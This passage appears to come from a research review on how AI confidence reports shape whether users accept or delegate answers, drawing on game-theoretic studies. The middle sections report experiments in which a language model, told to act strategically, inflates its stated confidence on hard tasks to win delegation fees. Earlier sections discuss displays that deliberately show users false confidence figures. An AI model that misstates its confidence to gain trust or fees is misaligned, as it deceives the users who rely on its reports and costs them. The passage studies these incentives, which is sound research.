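Both kinds of mistake were equally bad in these tasks. With m = 1 and s = 1, the translator would see 96% instead of 90% and accept 82% of her assistant's losing answers instead of 76%. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that a designer could fit the display to a different loss function when mistakes are serious, but this requires knowing how much a mistake harms the user.

### Honesty, learning and differences between users

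The most obvious objection is that the display gives people false information. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that it can mislead users and say the method is not suitable for practical use. Correcting a display for the curve of prospect theory raises the same objection, although the correction aims only to make the user believe the true figure. A false figure can also do harm if it is used for other decisions, such as whether the translator should check an answer.

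*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes a way to influence users without deceiving them. The system divides its confidence figures into a few ranges, with boundaries chosen to improve decisions despite users' biases, and shows only the range. If the translator's assistant were calibrated, it could tell her only whether an answer was more or less than 75% likely to be right. Both statements would be true, and she could no longer read a 70% as 77% and accept the answer. But she would have to treat a 76% answer and a 99% answer the same way.

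Users may also learn that the confidence figures are distorted. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback and treated each person's behaviour as fixed. Li and Steyvers did give feedback, and their participants largely recognised an AI's overconfidence within 50 rounds. Once users discount the figures, the designer has to exaggerate more to get the same effect, until every answer is shown with nearly 100% confidence and the figures no longer distinguish one answer from another.

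Finally, the same display has to serve users who differ. One of the translator's colleagues has a loss ratio of 1 and gains €40 on average from using an answer that is 70% likely to be right. If the display shows her 1% for that answer because 1% suits the translator, she loses most of this gain.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies a similar problem with numerical recommendations. An adviser knows what a client's AI assistant will say, but not whether the client will ask it. Suppose the right figure is 100, the assistant says 80, and a client who hears both takes the average. The adviser should say 120 to a client who asks the assistant and 100 to one who doesn't. If half of clients ask, recommending 104 to everyone minimizes the average squared error. Clients who ask the assistant then end up at 92, and the others at 104.

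Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment with 69 people. They tested a simple version of this counteraction, which assumed that people weigh two recommendations equally and ignore their own first estimate. It reduced participants' average error but did not eliminate it. Participants actually gave their first estimate about a third of the weight.

### A reputation for honesty and a reputation for ability

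In *The Confidence Game*, the AI has an interest of its own. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model a user who gets a series of tasks and a confidence report from an AI agent on each. She can do the task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay the agent a smaller fee to do it, which may fail. She should delegate when the probability of success is above

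$$1-\frac{\text{effort}-\text{fee}}{\text{reward}}$$

In their experiment, the reward is 1, the effort 0.5 and the fee 0.1, so the threshold is 60%. Compared with doing the task herself, the user gains 0.4 if the delegated task succeeds and loses 0.6 if it fails, so the loss ratio is 1.5.

The agent has an 85% chance of success on an easy task and 15% on a hard one. It knows which kind it faces and reports one of these two figures. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one 20%. An honest agent always reports the true figure, while a strategic one reports whichever figure brings in the most fees. It earns the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is able or whether it is honest, and she sees whether it succeeds only if she delegates.

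She therefore has to learn about honesty and ability at the same time, and one observation can move the two beliefs in opposite directions. In the next table, she starts with even odds on both and expects strategic agents to claim 85% every time. The last column shows the chance of success she would assign to an 85% claim in the following round.

| What she sees | Agent is honest | Agent is able | Next claim of 85% |
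|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| Claims 85% and succeeds | 46% | 75% | 68% |
| Claims 85% and fails | 13% | 36% | 45% |
| States 15%, and she does the task herself | 100% | 20% | 85% |

When an agent reports 85% confidence and then succeeds, the user thinks it more able but slightly less honest, because strategic agents report 85% more often than honest ones do. If the agent admits that a task is hard, she thinks it less able but certainly honest, and she will believe its next claim.

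Honest reporting still isn't an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side gains by departing from). Suppose the user expects every agent to be honest. She then takes every claim of 85% to mean that the task is easy, and blames any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore claim 85%, collect the fee and lose nothing when it fails. Once she allows for such false claims, failures do count against the agent, but by then it is no longer reporting honestly. In the last round, the agent has no future fees to protect, so it claims 85% whenever that gets it the task.

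Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two rounds. If the user trusts the agent enough to keep delegating after a failure, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task. If a failure would end her trust, as in the table, the agent bluffs on every hard task only when it values this round's fee at more than 0.85 times the next round's. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks, and with the table's even odds their formulas give a rate of 65%.

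An agent can also report 15% confidence on an easy task to hide that it is easy. This benefits the agent only if the user takes the low figure as at least as good a sign as the high one, which requires her to believe that honest agents are a minority.

### What a language model reported

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, play the agent. They described the game to the model, gave it the true chance of success, and varied the user's beliefs and the importance of the first round. In 4,000 trials, the model reported an 85% chance of success on 56% of the tasks where the true chance was 15%. On easy tasks, it reported the true chance 98% of the time.

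The researchers told the model in the prompt that it was a strategic agent, that its signal need not match the truth and that it should maximise its payoff. The 56% measures how far a model exploits an incentive when instructed to, and doesn't show that ordinary assistants pursue such an aim. The rate also depends on the wording, and ranged from 62% to 86% under the other prompts that the researchers compared on the same set of situations.

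The model bluffed less than is optimal in theory. Where the only equilibrium was to bluff on every hard task, it bluffed on 72% of them. The payoffs it wrote down before choosing may explain why. Where the user was certain to accept a claim of 85% confidence, it estimated the chance that she would accept at 68% on average. It also counted damage to its reputation from failure even where there would have been none.

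In a second test, the model had to estimate its own chances on 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions. It answered each question once without the game and once as a strategic agent in the game, with some questions repeated.

| | Outside the game | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Answers that were right | 73% | 67% |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 29 points | 14 points |
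| Right answers among those stated at 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The third row matters most to a user, because a smaller difference gives her less information for deciding which answers to accept. The second row shows that the game also made the answers worse, so part of the growth in overconfidence did not come from exaggerated reports. The researchers could not find out why the answers got worse.

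### What the distortion costs

To estimate the harm, Arghal and colleagues calculated how a user would do over two rounds with an agent that reports as the model did. A user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Fully knowing how the agent reports recovers only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs to recover the rest.

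A single round, in which agents are equally likely to be honest or strategic and tasks are equally likely to be easy or hard, shows why knowing how often agents bluff helps the user so little. Of 100 tasks, 50 are easy. If all agents are honest, the user delegates those 50 and earns 12.5 more rewards than if she did every task herself. If half of the agents are strategic and bluff on 56% of their hard tasks, she also delegates 14 hard tasks, and her gain falls to 6.2. Tasks with a claimed 85% chance of success then actually succeed 70% of the time, which is still above her threshold of 60%. Even if she learns the exact bluffing rate, she should therefore keep delegating all 64 tasks, and her gain stays the same.

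The experiment measured only the first round, so the totals rest partly on the researchers' assumption that strategic agents always bluff in the second. About two-thirds of the face-value user's loss falls in the second round. The 71% covers only what she could recover by reading the reports better. Someone who knew something about the task or could easily check an answer might recover more, but the game allows for neither.

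The harm is smaller when more of the agents are able. A user who takes reports at face value and meets only strategic agents breaks even when 64% of them are able. If all of them are able, she still gains 36% less than she would have from honest reporting.

### A noisy user in the same game

The user in these calculations applies Bayes' rule exactly and takes the option with the higher payoff in each round, so she never delegates just to learn about the agent. A quantal responder would delegate with probability

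$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\lambda\left[2.5\,v-1.5\right]\right)}$$

which is the earlier logit rule with β = 1.5. The unit of payoff is the 0.4 that she gains from a delegated success. With λ = 2, a user who believes the reports delegates 78% of the tasks reported at 85% and 10% of those reported at 15%. The strategic agent still does better by claiming 85%, so honest reporting fails for her too. This holds at any precision above zero, because she always delegates more often after the report that makes success look likelier.

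A user's random errors make each bluff less harmful, but they also reduce what she gains from honest agents. In the example with 100 tasks, a user who makes random errors and believes the reports gains 7.6 rewards with honest agents and 3.3 when half of them are strategic. She loses 4.3 rewards to the bluffs, which is less than the 6.3 lost by the user who makes no random errors, but a larger share of her gain.

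Noise could also make the agent bolder, since a failure no longer ends the user's trust for certain, but the effect depends on the amount of noise. With the even odds of the earlier table, if the user makes no errors, a bluff raises the agent's chance of this round's fee by 100 percentage points and lowers its chance of the next fee by 85. At λ = 2, the changes are 43 and 35 points, so the ratio of gain to loss is almost the same. At λ = 10, they are 60 and 73 points, because the user is close to indifferent about the first claim of 85% but almost certain to stop delegating after a failure. An agent that values both fees equally would then no longer bluff on every hard task.

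Replacing a Bayesian user with a noisy one makes the most difference when the user distrusts the agent. A Bayesian user who distrusts it enough never delegates, so its reports don't matter and she learns nothing more about how it performs. A noisy user still delegates occasionally and so keeps learning, but this also gives the agent a reason to bluff, which it didn't have with the Bayesian user.

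### Quantal response equilibrium

In these calculations only the user makes random errors. In McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium, every player does, and every player correctly anticipates the errors of the others. Player i chooses option a with probability

$$P_i(a)=\frac{\exp\left(\lambda_i U_i(a)\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\lambda_i U_i(a')\right)}$$

where $U_i(a)$ is the expected payoff of that option, given the probabilities with which the other players actually choose. The equilibrium is a set of probabilities that satisfies this equation for everyone at once.

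In the last round of the Confidence Game, suppose the user gives even odds that the agent is honest and even odds that it is able, and both players have a precision of 2 (measured per fee for the agent). The equations then hold when a strategic agent claims 85% on 68% of tasks, and the user delegates 56% of the time after that claim and 17% of the time after a report of 15%. Without noise, the strategic agent would always claim 85%, and the user would always delegate after that claim. With noise, the strategic agent claims 85% equally often on easy and hard tasks because the fee is the same for both, so its reports carry no information about the task.

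The experiment with gpt-oss-120b offers some support for one part of quantal response equilibrium, the prediction that errors become rarer as more is at stake. Excluding trials in which the model gave both reports the same payoff, it chose the report with the higher stated payoff about 92% of the time when the two payoffs were close, and always when they were far apart. But the model predicted the user's behavior incorrectly, and the equilibrium requires correct expectations. The experiment also cannot test the equilibrium as a whole, because a fixed Bayesian rule stood in for the user. A proper test would need people who decide for money whether to delegate, an AI that gains from their trust, and enough rounds to estimate both precisions.

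### Several advisers with different interests

A user who can't find one trustworthy adviser might still do well with several. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each system favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drug. If every relevant company has a system in the market, the preferences for particular drugs cancel out on average, leaving only the doctor's own aim.

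The general assumption is that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, plus a constant, matches the user's payoff to within ε in every situation. Each adviser commits in advance to how it will converse. The user talks to each adviser separately, truthfully reports what she expects from each option as she goes, and then chooses by the logit rule. In equilibrium, no adviser can gain by changing how it converses.

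In particular, no adviser gains by switching to the conversation that an adviser with exactly the user's aims would choose. If the switch leads to the same outcome whichever adviser makes it, then it also doesn't raise the weighted average of their payoffs, which is nearly the user's payoff. So the user is already doing about as well as she would after the switch.

Quantal response matters because a switch by one adviser may leave her with slightly different beliefs from a switch by another. If she always took the best option, a difference between 74.9% and 75.1% could reverse her decision and change the outcome completely. Under the logit rule, it hardly changes her choice probabilities. If a perfectly aligned adviser could teach her the expected payoff of each option to within η, her payoff in equilibrium is at least

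$$U^{*}-2\varepsilon-\left(e^{4\lambda\eta}-1\right)$$

where U* is what she would get, with the same noisy choices, from that adviser alone.

A high precision increases the last term, while a low precision increases her loss from random errors, which is at most ln(n)/λ for n options. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, there are two options, and η is 0.01. The sum of the two terms is smallest at a λ of about 4, where it is 0.35, so the guarantee is weak. With η at 0.001, the smallest sum falls to 0.11. These are worst-case figures and real losses could be much smaller, but "near-optimal" here depends on the user learning her payoffs very accurately.

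She is also boundedly rational only in her final choice. Before that, she must draw exact Bayesian conclusions from several conversations, knowing how each adviser converses. This doesn't describe a user who reads stated confidence through her own b and w.

The assumption about averages fails if all the advisers want the same thing and the user doesn't. In the Confidence Game, an agent's payoff depends only on whether the user delegates, not on whether the task succeeds. No weighted average of such payoffs can match the user's, so adding more such agents would give her no protection under the theorem.

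Collina and colleagues tested the assumption on films, ethical judgements and opinion surveys. For the films and surveys, a weighted average of many language models' ratings or answers came closer to human ones than any single model did. The result was similar for the ethical judgements, but there a language model with a handwritten prompt stood in for the human. The researchers also simulated competition between advisers, without human users. They call their solution a quantal response equilibrium, but only the user's choices are noisy, while the advisers always choose their best reply. It therefore differs from McKelvey and Palfrey's equilibrium, which the simulations don't test.

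### Changing what the user gains from checking

A designer can change the user's incentives instead of the AI's. *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, a position paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that an uncertainty display is part of a repeated game. The designer decides what the AI signals, whether the user can verify an answer as well as accept it, and the consequences of each response. Over time, users settle into a policy, ideally accepting answers when the AI signals confidence and verifying them when it doesn't.

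Arghal and colleagues describe a pilot study of such a design with 180 people. The pilot added feedback after every item and a scoring rule that rewarded or penalised the user's response. People checked answers more often, and the rate at which they accepted wrong answers unchecked fell by roughly half.

This fits the maze experiments, in which larger bonuses made people follow fewer wrong suggestions. But the design changed feedback and payoffs together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. More checking isn't always better, since a check can take more effort than it's worth.

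The assistant in the pilot also followed a fixed rule for its signals. The study therefore shows that users respond to the rules of the game, but not how an AI that benefits when users accept its answers would respond to users who check more. These users would be harder to exploit because feedback on every item also shows them the outcomes of answers they reject. The user in the Confidence Game never sees those outcomes.
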